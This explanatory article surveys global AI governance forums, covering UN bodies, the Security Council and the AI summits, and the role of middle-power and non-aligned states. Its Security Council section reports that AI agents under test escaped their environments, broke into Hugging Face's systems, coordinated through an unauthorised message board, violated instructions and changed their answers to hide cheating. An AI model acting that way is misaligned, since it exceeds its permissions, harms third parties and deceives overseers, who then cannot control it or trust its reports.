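# Global AI governance forums and the role of non-aligned and middle-power states

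## The forums, the states and the two agendas

Global AI governance means the rules, institutions and agreements through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019. Initiatives multiplied from 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT made general-purpose AI familiar to the public. Governments now discuss AI at the United Nations, at a series of summits with changing hosts, in clubs such as the G7 and BRICS, in arms-control talks and, since July 2026, in a new organisation in Shanghai. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The other 191 UN members mostly use what those companies make, and much of the diplomacy concerns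 how much say these states get.

### Forums and the texts they produce

A multilateral forum, such as the 193-member UN General Assembly, is open in principle to all states. A plurilateral forum is a limited group of states that take part by invitation or by choice. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies, BRICS (named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) has grown to ten states, and the host government of an AI summit decides whom to invite.

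Universal bodies have the stronger claim to speak for everyone, but they are slow. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls them "often lumbering, outdated, and sclerotic" and sees more promise in small coalitions that others may join later. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group convened by the Secretary-General, accepts that selective groups make sense at an early stage, while norms compete and governments experiment. But it argues that selectivity later becomes self-defeating, because AI systems and accidents spread beyond member countries and separate groups may end up with incompatible rules. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* disagrees, arguing that consolidating AI governance in a central body would be premature and that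 many decentralised efforts are better suited to such a new and complex problem.

The texts these forums produce differ in legal force, and their titles are a poor guide to it. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states, whatever its name, so a "convention", a "protocol" or an "agreement" can each be one. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the new body in Shanghai, illustrates the gap between these two steps. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had just become the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's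 *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Even a binding treaty can impose very limited obligations, so its articles matter more than its title.

A resolution is a text that a standing body adopts. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the General Assembly's resolutions are recommendations to states, and only the Security Council can adopt binding ones. But the Assembly can set up its own bodies. In August 2025 it set the terms for two of them in resolution 79/325, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

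A negotiated declaration has less force than a treaty but more weight than a press release, because states bargain over its wording and then endorse it. *Declarations*, an entry in the United Nations thesaurus, describes such acts as lacking the binding force of a legal norm while still expressing "a commitment of will". Newspapers often write that states "signed" a declaration, which makes it sound like a treaty. A co-chairs' summary has less standing than a declaration because the chairs issue it on their own responsibility and no state has negotiated or adopted it. Voluntary commitments are promises that companies or governments make about their own conduct, with no court or inspector to enforce them.

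Most of the output on AI is non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the frameworks of the OECD, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and others as a patchwork of guiding principles that are primarily voluntary and hard to enforce across borders. Respondents in the Advisory Body's consultations noted that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for building such functions around AI as a technology. Non-binding texts can still matter. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the UN's new AI bodies "mostly powerless" but able to set important global agendas.

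| Venue | Since | Who may join | How it decides | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 1945 | All UN members | Majority vote, often consensus | Resolutions (recommendations) |
| UN Security Council | 1945 | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto | Resolutions, some binding |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | All UN members, plus stakeholders | Discussion without votes | Co-chairs' summary |
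| OECD | 1961 | States that the members admit | Consensus | Principles, recommendations |
| G7 | 1975 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Consensus | Declarations, voluntary codes |
| G20 | 1999 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Declarations |
| BRICS | 2009 | States that the members invite | Consensus | Declarations |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1980 | Any state that accepts the treaty | Consensus | Treaty protocols |
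| AI summits | 2023 | Guests of the host | Each state endorses or declines | Declarations, voluntary commitments |
| WAICO | 2026 | States that join its founding treaty | Still setting up in November 2026 | Cooperation and capacity-building |
| The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 2026 | States that choose to back it | Each state decides for itself | Political appeal |

Under consensus, any member can block a text, which pulls the wording towards what the least willing member will accept. At a summit, a state can decline to endorse a declaration but cannot stop others from endorsing it. The German research institute GIGA counted 62 countries that signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom, which together accounted for roughly 40 per cent of global AI funding, declined. A declaration can have many signatories without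 reaching the main AI developers, and the way a forum makes decisions affects which of the two it is likely to achieve.

### Middle powers and non-aligned states

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should build a new order through flexible coalitions. He did not specify which states he meant. In *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, a paper from the South African Institute of International Affairs, Dória and de Carvalho (2026) argue that the speech offered little to Brazil, South Africa or Indonesia if it was addressed to wealthy Western allies, and that it assumed a unity middle powers do not have if it was addressed to all of them.

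The term "middle power" has long been ambiguous. Patrick traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero, who placed a middling class of states between the great and the small, and finds no agreed definition, threshold or list of members today. Some definitions use size, measured by indicators such as population and GDP, and most of the G20 apart from the United States and China could qualify on that basis. Others use conduct. Canadian and Australian scholars and diplomats built the concept around states that mediate, assemble coalitions and act as "good international citizens", and Patrick similarly looks for a problem-solving mindset and real independence. Dória and de Carvalho report that scholars of the Global South have been more sceptical and define such states by their position in an international hierarchy and by a wish to reform it. They add that the contrast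 between conformist Northern and reformist Southern middle powers has weakened. Some governments also reject the label for their own countries.

In AI diplomacy, it is most useful to define a middle power as a state that cannot match the United States or China in AI but has enough wealth, skill, market or diplomatic weight to affect outcomes, especially together with others. This definition includes both states that defend the existing order and states that want to change it.

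"Non-aligned" also has two meanings. Formally, it means belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from 1961, has about 120 member states and grew out of the refusal of newly independent countries to join either Cold War bloc. The movement's origins are usually traced to a 1955 meeting of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia. More loosely, the word describes any state that avoids tying itself to either the United States or China. Van Nieuwkerk's *Striving to Excel?* examines one example, South Africa's policy of "active nonalignment". Patrick calls the current practice "multi-alignment", in which a government joins many groupings to have more options.

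These groups overlap with two others. The Global South is the usual term for the developing and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The Group of 77 (G77) is their main negotiating bloc at the UN and usually speaks together with China.

Seven states that recur in AI diplomacy show how poorly the categories match. Canada is the easiest to classify. It belongs to the G7, the G20 and NATO, and the textbook definition of a middle power was more or less based on it. Norway fits the same tradition; CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, lists the Nordic states with Canada and Australia as the concept's original "poster children". But Norway is outside the G20 and has fewer than six million people, so it qualifies more by its conduct and money than by its size. Both countries are American allies, and neither is non-aligned in either sense.

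Brazil is large enough to be a middle power but rejects the label. Its diplomats prefer "global player", and it has campaigned for decades for a permanent seat on the Security Council. It is only an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement, but it is non-aligned in the looser sense because it keeps close economic ties with both the United States and China without committing exclusively to either. India is a founder of the Movement and a member of both BRICS and the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Analysts mostly class India as a middle power, according to *A post-Western global order in the making?*, a study from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA). India sees itself as a future great power, and Dória and de Carvalho left it out of their comparison for roughly that reason.

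Indonesia comes closest to fitting both terms. It hosted the Bandung conference, describes its foreign policy as *bebas aktif* (independent and active), and under President Joko Widodo adopted the term "middle power" in its national development plan. It joined BRICS in January 2025 and later made a minerals trade deal with the United States. It also co-founded WAICO.

The United Arab Emirates and Kenya are harder to classify. Both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. The Emirates also host American forces, joined BRICS in 2024 and have spent heavily on data centres and their own AI models. Their population is small, and their influence in AI comes from capital and energy. Kenya has neither the Emirates' money nor a seat in the G20, and the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Its influence comes from its standing in East Africa, the UN headquarters in Nairobi and its regular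 participation in international initiatives. When governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, Kenya was the only African member. Dória and de Carvalho exclude even Nigeria from their comparison, because it has not yet turned its influence in Africa into influence over the G20's agenda. Kenya would not be a middle power by that standard, but by the practical standard it can be one on some issues, when it acts with other states.

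### The inclusive-development and safety agendas

The inclusive-development agenda is the view that AI governance should first widen access to computing power, skills, data and benefits. Its supporters worry that compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, and the income it generates will stay in a few countries and companies. Their main remedy is capacity-building, which means training, funding, infrastructure and institutional help that let a country develop, use and regulate AI. The Advisory Body estimated the money needed at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than one per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The agenda also concerns who makes decisions about AI governance. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 promised to "promote equal rights and opportunities for all nations". Global Partners Digital (2023), which quotes this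 promise, notes that the initiative was announced a day after new American restrictions on advanced chips. At the launch of WAICO in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

The safety agenda is the view that AI governance should first prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through testing, incident reporting and limits. The Advisory Body wrote that AI's inner workings are still too poorly understood for anyone to control fully what a system produces or to predict how the technology will develop. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, stresses in *Global Governance of AI* that harms from AI do not stay within one jurisdiction. A limit that one country imposes on its own developers therefore protects its people only in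 part, so supporters of the agenda look for international arrangements that cover every state able to build dangerous systems. The Advisory Body similarly held that "red lines", prohibitions comparable to the ban on human cloning, would need worldwide acceptance and monitoring before anyone could enforce them. The Institute also wants the benefits of AI to spread across the globe, and the Advisory Body wants both wider access and protection from harm, so the agendas differ over which aim should come first.

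### The 118 countries outside

In 2024 the Advisory Body tried to count who was taking part in AI governance. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity from October 2023, so its findings are those of experts and commit no government. It took seven initiatives from outside the UN system, each of them spanning more than one region:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019);
- the G20 AI principles (2019);
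- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024);
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that began work in 2020 (2022);
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit (2023);
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024).

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI then counted how many of the seven each of the 193 UN members was party to. The slides for its *Governing AI for Humanity* define being party as having co-signed the relevant document. Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count by itself. Of the 193 countries, 118 were party to none and 44 to one or two. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven.

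Participation differed sharply by region. In the UN's African group, 48 of 54 states were party to nothing in the sample, as were 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The same was true of one of the 23 states in Eastern Europe and none in the group of Western European and other states.

The number of countries with a full score depends partly on the sample. All seven are members of the G7, and one of the seven items was a G7 statement, so no other country could have scored more than six. Including the Council of Europe's drafting group had a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. Nearly every European state belongs to the Council, so Andorra and San Marino count as included, while nine of the 60 leading AI nations are among the 118 countries that scored zero. The gap between Africa and Europe is not just a result of the sample, but a different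 choice of seven items would have changed the totals.

The count also deliberately omits UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which were open to almost all states, as well as regional work such as that of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The 118 countries were outside a particular set of plurilateral initiatives, but they still had some voice on AI. This qualifies UN News (2025)'s description of a UN meeting in September 2025 as the first time that all 193 members would have a say in how international AI governance develops.

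Endorsements are a weak measure of influence. A state that wrote half a declaration scores one, the same as a state that only accepted the final text, and the method gives a summit statement the same weight as years of work on a convention. A zero is also ambiguous, because some governments were not invited, while others may have had no interest or no official available. The Advisory Body acknowledged that the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention were open to non-members, but doubted that this would widen representation fast enough.

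The figure also dates from the middle of 2024, and the Advisory Body expected its survey to be out of date within months. RPC's *Part 4*, a law firm's guide to AI regulation, counts 92 countries and international organisations as endorsers of the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Laos and Pakistan, which had signed none of the seven texts, are founding members of WAICO. Including these initiatives would bring the count below 118. Even in 2024, participation extended beyond the great powers. Brazil, India and Indonesia were in the sample through the G20, Norway through the OECD, and Kenya and the United Arab Emirates through the Bletchley Declaration. The states outside all seven initiatives were mostly smaller or poorer than any of these.

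## The UN Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and the Security Council

The 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body reviewed each have one vote in the UN General Assembly, as do the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The Assembly passed its first two general resolutions on AI in 2024, one sponsored by the United States and one by China.

The United States led resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. It encourages states to develop safeguards and testing for AI systems, and calls on them to stop using any system they cannot operate in line with human rights law. China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. It calls on states to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and technology, and to keep the business environment open and non-discriminatory. The wording on the business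 environment fits Chinese complaints about American limits on chip exports. The first text is closer to the safety agenda and the second to the inclusive-development agenda, although the American text also presents safe AI as a means to sustainable development. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's text.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact's section on AI, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance capacity-building. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to a recommendation of the High-level Advisory Body.

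The Compact left the design of both bodies open, and governments negotiated it in New York from January to August 2025. Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the talks, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the draft of 24 June explicitly narrowed the resolution to non-military AI. The next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied the same limit to all the work of the panel and the Dialogue, so neither body can take up autonomous weapons or AI in targeting.

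The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) records no vote. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, presents the consensus as a sign of broad international support. Strictly, the consensus shows only that no state asked for a vote, and the United States did ask for one six months later.

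### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is tasked with issuing assessments "synthesizing and analyzing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to the resolution as quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. It does no experiments of its own. Under the resolution, its annual reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing any.

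The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* sets out the rules on membership of the Scientific Panel. Forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and disclose conflicts of interest. The appointments must balance gender and geography, and the members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so experts from the United States and China can together hold at most four of the 40 seats.

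The Secretary-General picks the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, according to the press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. An independent review preceded the final choice. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The co-chairs they chose are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

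Appointments of this kind usually pass without a vote. On 12 February 2026, however, the United States requested a recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. It argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

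Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) called the margin overwhelming, which is true of the votes cast, but only 121 of the 193 members voted or abstained. The other 72 took no part, whether from indifference, caution or absence. The list of supporters is more revealing than the margin, because America's allies in Europe and Asia sided with Russia, China and many developing countries, according to the Inquirer. For Washington's partners, the panel was evidently an easy way to keep a UN process going, since it commits them only to receiving a report. American opposition could not stop the panel because the Assembly decides by majority.

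### The preliminary report

The panel published a preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue. In ITU's summary, the report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with how fast AI's capabilities are growing. Secretary-General António Guterres drew three warnings from the report when he opened the Dialogue, according to the UN's transcript of the session, *Setting the Scene*.

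Guterres's first warning was also about speed. He said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, and that AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight. Institutions designed for machines that follow commands, he warned, are not ready for machines that make choices. His second warning was about power. A handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent, he said, and most nations have had no say in decisions that will affect them. His third was that AI-generated lies can now persuade people as effectively as the truth, while anyone can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

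Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, concluded from the panel's presentation that regulators need to keep monitoring AI agents after release. These systems use tools and carry out many steps by themselves, and their behaviour may change after release, whereas regulators have mostly thought of oversight as a check on a fixed model. Gill suggested staged deployment, controlled testing environments and lists of risks that officials update as they learn. The panel also questioned whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for the harm their AI products cause, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

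Speakers attributed to the panel a figure that came from the Advisory Body in 2024. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology, told the Dialogue that the panel's preliminary assessment had found 118 countries "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance. That figure covered only seven documents and predates several new forums.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, credit the panel with raising the concentration of AI development and possible misuse by governments. But they criticize its report for seldom naming the companies and officials whose choices cause the harms. This is partly because the panel is appointed by governments and must not prescribe policy, which leaves it little room to assign blame.

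### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Aneja and Gupta read the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western group. ITU, UNESCO and two offices of the UN Secretariat ran the secretariat for this session.

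Preparation began in January with regional, thematic and online consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share. When ITU compared the priorities of different groups, only governments put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This suggests that the split over the two priorities is partly between governments and everyone else, as well as between rich and poor states. Governments were not necessarily indifferent to safety, since a ranking forces a choice and most governments are those of developing countries.

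The organisers arranged the meeting around four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI, from economic to linguistic ones;
- AI divides, including capacity-building and access;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and whether different countries' rules can work together;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Delegations came from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres had told the opening session that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but 30 of them did not send a delegation. Still, 163 is more than twice the number that signed the 2025 Paris summit statement. Aneja and Gupta write that the United States stayed outside the Dialogue or at its edge, which they consider a serious loss because American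 policy shapes what smaller and allied countries do.

In his speech, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them. He called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that a child can reach, keep it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. He said that humans must make the final decisions in justice, health care and policing, and that AI companies should publish their carbon, water and land use. On capacity, he called public spending for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure in a year. He promised the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.

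The session on safety was more technical and dealt with interoperability, meaning that countries keep their own laws but can understand and rely on each other's tests and records. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of that morning, Bogantes Zamora opened with figures on how concentrated AI development is. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. She argued that whoever has the computers also decides which risks to measure, in which languages, and whose certificates count.

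Costa Rica proposed that governments work on a "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting. It would consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and safety tests in many languages. Countries could later recognise each other's audits and certificates, and poorer ones could phase in the requirements as their institutions allowed. This is a safety proposal, mostly about testing and incident reporting, but it came from a developing country, whose minister defended it on grounds of fairness.

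Other speakers had already tried parts of this. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that a comparison of the G7's voluntary framework for AI developers with that of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had found far more common points than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian software company, was less optimistic. His company had built an AI model to match up the requirements of different rulebooks, and the result was unsatisfactory. He said that "transparency" in an international technical standard means that a company can explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce evidence such as system logs. Ahmed thought that a shared vocabulary would not be enough and that someone would have to compare the rules one control at a time.

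### What the co-chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar recorded the Dialogue in a co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds significant promise for development, as long as countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
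3. Human rights, and above all the protection of children from harm, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts closer together.

The transcripts come from speech-recognition software and are not official records, but they are good enough to compare with this list. López's opening remarks are close to the first two points. She told delegates that taking part requires skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions, not just being in the room. The emphasis on children follows Guterres's speech but leaves out the pledge and its three rules.

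Frontier safety fared worse, although Guterres put it first among his priorities. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that co-chaired the safety session with Costa Rica, repeated his call for common baselines the next morning, but none of the four areas of convergence mentions frontier systems, testing or incident reports. Costa Rica's list of five tasks was reduced to the phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches". Apart from that phrase, the session on safe and trustworthy AI is reflected mainly in the condition that countries weigh opportunities against risks.

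Two explanations seem plausible. A record of convergence favours what nobody disputes, and few governments will argue against more investment in skills. The order of the list is also closer to the priorities that governments gave in the consultations, with capacity near the top, than to those of the other participants. The summary is a modest gain for developing countries because they can cite it when they ask for money and technology, but it does not oblige donors to provide either.

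### Criticism, and the road to New York

Five civil-society coalitions published a joint assessment on 31 July, before the co-chairs had issued their summary. According to the Global Network Initiative, the coalitions thanked the co-chairs and called the meeting a welcome beginning, but said that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation, that discussion of human rights varied from one theme to another, and that civil society had few chances to talk with governments directly.

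Several of their requests are mundane, but they are probably a better guide to who could take part than the attendance figures. They asked the secretariat to help participants from the Global South obtain visas, to tell speakers they were on the list, and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted a clearer account of what co-chairs and facilitators do, and a way for people who could not attend or did not get to speak to contribute. A small organisation flying in from Africa or South Asia may face all of these problems, while a government with a permanent mission in Geneva has few of them.

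The coalitions also wanted the summary to adopt a precautionary approach to AI and to name uses that states should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. The co-chairs partly accommodated them by including human rights among the four areas of convergence. But the areas contain no prohibitions or precautionary principle, and they mention the participation of non-governmental groups only in general terms.

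Aneja and Gupta argue, more fundamentally, that the Dialogue treats wider access to AI as good in itself and so ignores who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads through poor countries. They also think that researchers and civil society had documented most of the harms long before the Geneva meeting, so another forum adds little unless it leads to obligations. Their proposals include mandatory disclosure by frontier companies, enforceable red lines, and regional meetings with their own funding and mandate.

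Gill had in effect given the UN's answer during the Dialogue. He called the Dialogue a horizontal platform through which countries learn from each other, contrasted it with a multilateral model he dated to the 1950s, and said his suggestions were guideposts, not prescriptions. This accurately describes what the Assembly authorised. But in describing it this way, Gill conceded the point about enforcement, and his description does not explain why a company or a powerful state would change its behaviour after such a discussion.

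The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments would have to agree on the wording themselves, which they did not have to do in Geneva, and any government that dislikes the wording could try to weaken it. More than 500 of the written submissions in 2026 asked for the process to continue. The civil-society coalitions want the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy that falls between the two Dialogues. Guterres, who has pushed the UN's work on AI since 2017, leaves office at the end of 2026.

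### The Security Council, September 2026

By the time the General Assembly opened its 81st session in September 2026, the Scientific Panel had given governments a documented case of safeguards falling behind, as the preliminary report had warned. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The panel's brief on AI agents explained how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Next Web's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

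The subject had also spread through the Assembly's General Debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders, where 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it, according to UN figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. A mention doesn't reveal a government's position, but the size of the increase shows that most governments now feel they should say something about AI.

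France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and convened a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists earlier formal meetings on AI that the United Kingdom called in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024. South Korea called another in September 2025. Council members had also held informal sessions on AI, including one on disinformation organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023 and another organised by Greece, France and South Korea in April 2025. The French meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

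France argued that AI falls within the Council's mandate for international peace and security because it puts dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Barrot also wanted AI capabilities to advance no faster than the human ability to understand, evaluate and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN.

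Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. Bengio said that agents from leading companies had violated their instructions, launched coordinated cyber attacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council. This went beyond the panel's mandate to inform without prescribing, and his words do not necessarily represent the agreed view of its 40 members.

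The four made overlapping proposals. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate incident reports and common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also proposed a notification system, along with a narrow agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons and a way for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents do.

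Delangue disagreed about the remedy and recommended more open-source tools. He saw the greatest danger in the unequal distribution of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions.

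The United States rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Speaking to the Council a year earlier, he had rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over the technology. The United States objects more to authority above the state than to talks. In the same month as Kratsios's warning about dialogue, it made a limited agreement with China on AI incidents, for which the briefers had requested a global system.

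China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position on who should decide. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (Afreen, 2026) reports that he called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against pursuing "digital hegemony". He also criticised exclusive technology alliances, which he said hold back smaller countries and split technical standards, and wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. Much of this was aimed at the United States and appeals to the Global South. He argued for global governance on grounds of access, which does not amount to accepting outside limits on China's own frontier models.

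Russia, often China's partner in the Council, was closer to the American position on this point. Its deputy ambassador said that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should set its own controls and any international dialogue should remain intergovernmental and based on consensus. The British foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents. The five permanent members therefore did not divide into their usual blocs.

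Among the ten elected members, Liberia made the fullest case for the Council's involvement. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that any technology that affects war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within the Council's mandate, and that states should build safeguards before a catastrophe. Lebuse (2026), in *AI beyond human control threatens global security, UN warned*, quotes his answer to those who would leave AI to other UN bodies: "Council engagement is not duplication, it is conflict prevention." Brown opposed both rules that would block useful innovation and complacency about dangerous development. Liberia is one of the world's poorest countries, and its speech shows that a developing country may care about safety as well as access.

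The meeting was a briefing, so France put no text to a vote. The United States could veto any binding resolution on frontier AI, and its position makes such a resolution unlikely. The Council discussed AI again on 24 November, this time focusing on its use with drones in war. *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Guterres again called for a future without "killer robots" at that meeting. By then, governments that wanted faster action on frontier models had begun to organise outside the UN, notably through the appeal Norway and Finland launched in September.

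## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Outside the UN, the most prominent forum on AI is a series of summits that began in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and continued in South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The series has no founding treaty, secretariat or fixed membership. The host government chooses the themes and guests and leads the drafting of the declaration, so each summit has reflected its host's priorities, with Britain putting catastrophic risk first and India access to AI. The number of countries endorsing the declaration rose from 28 at the British summit to 90 at the Indian one.

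### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to work out the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part. The countries included Britain, the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

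All the countries attending the summit agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, intentional or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to base national policies on it. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

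The group was smaller on the second day, when the subject was testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies, which together recognised that governments and developers should cooperate on testing models. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group did not include any African state, or China, India and Brazil, which had helped to describe the danger the day before.

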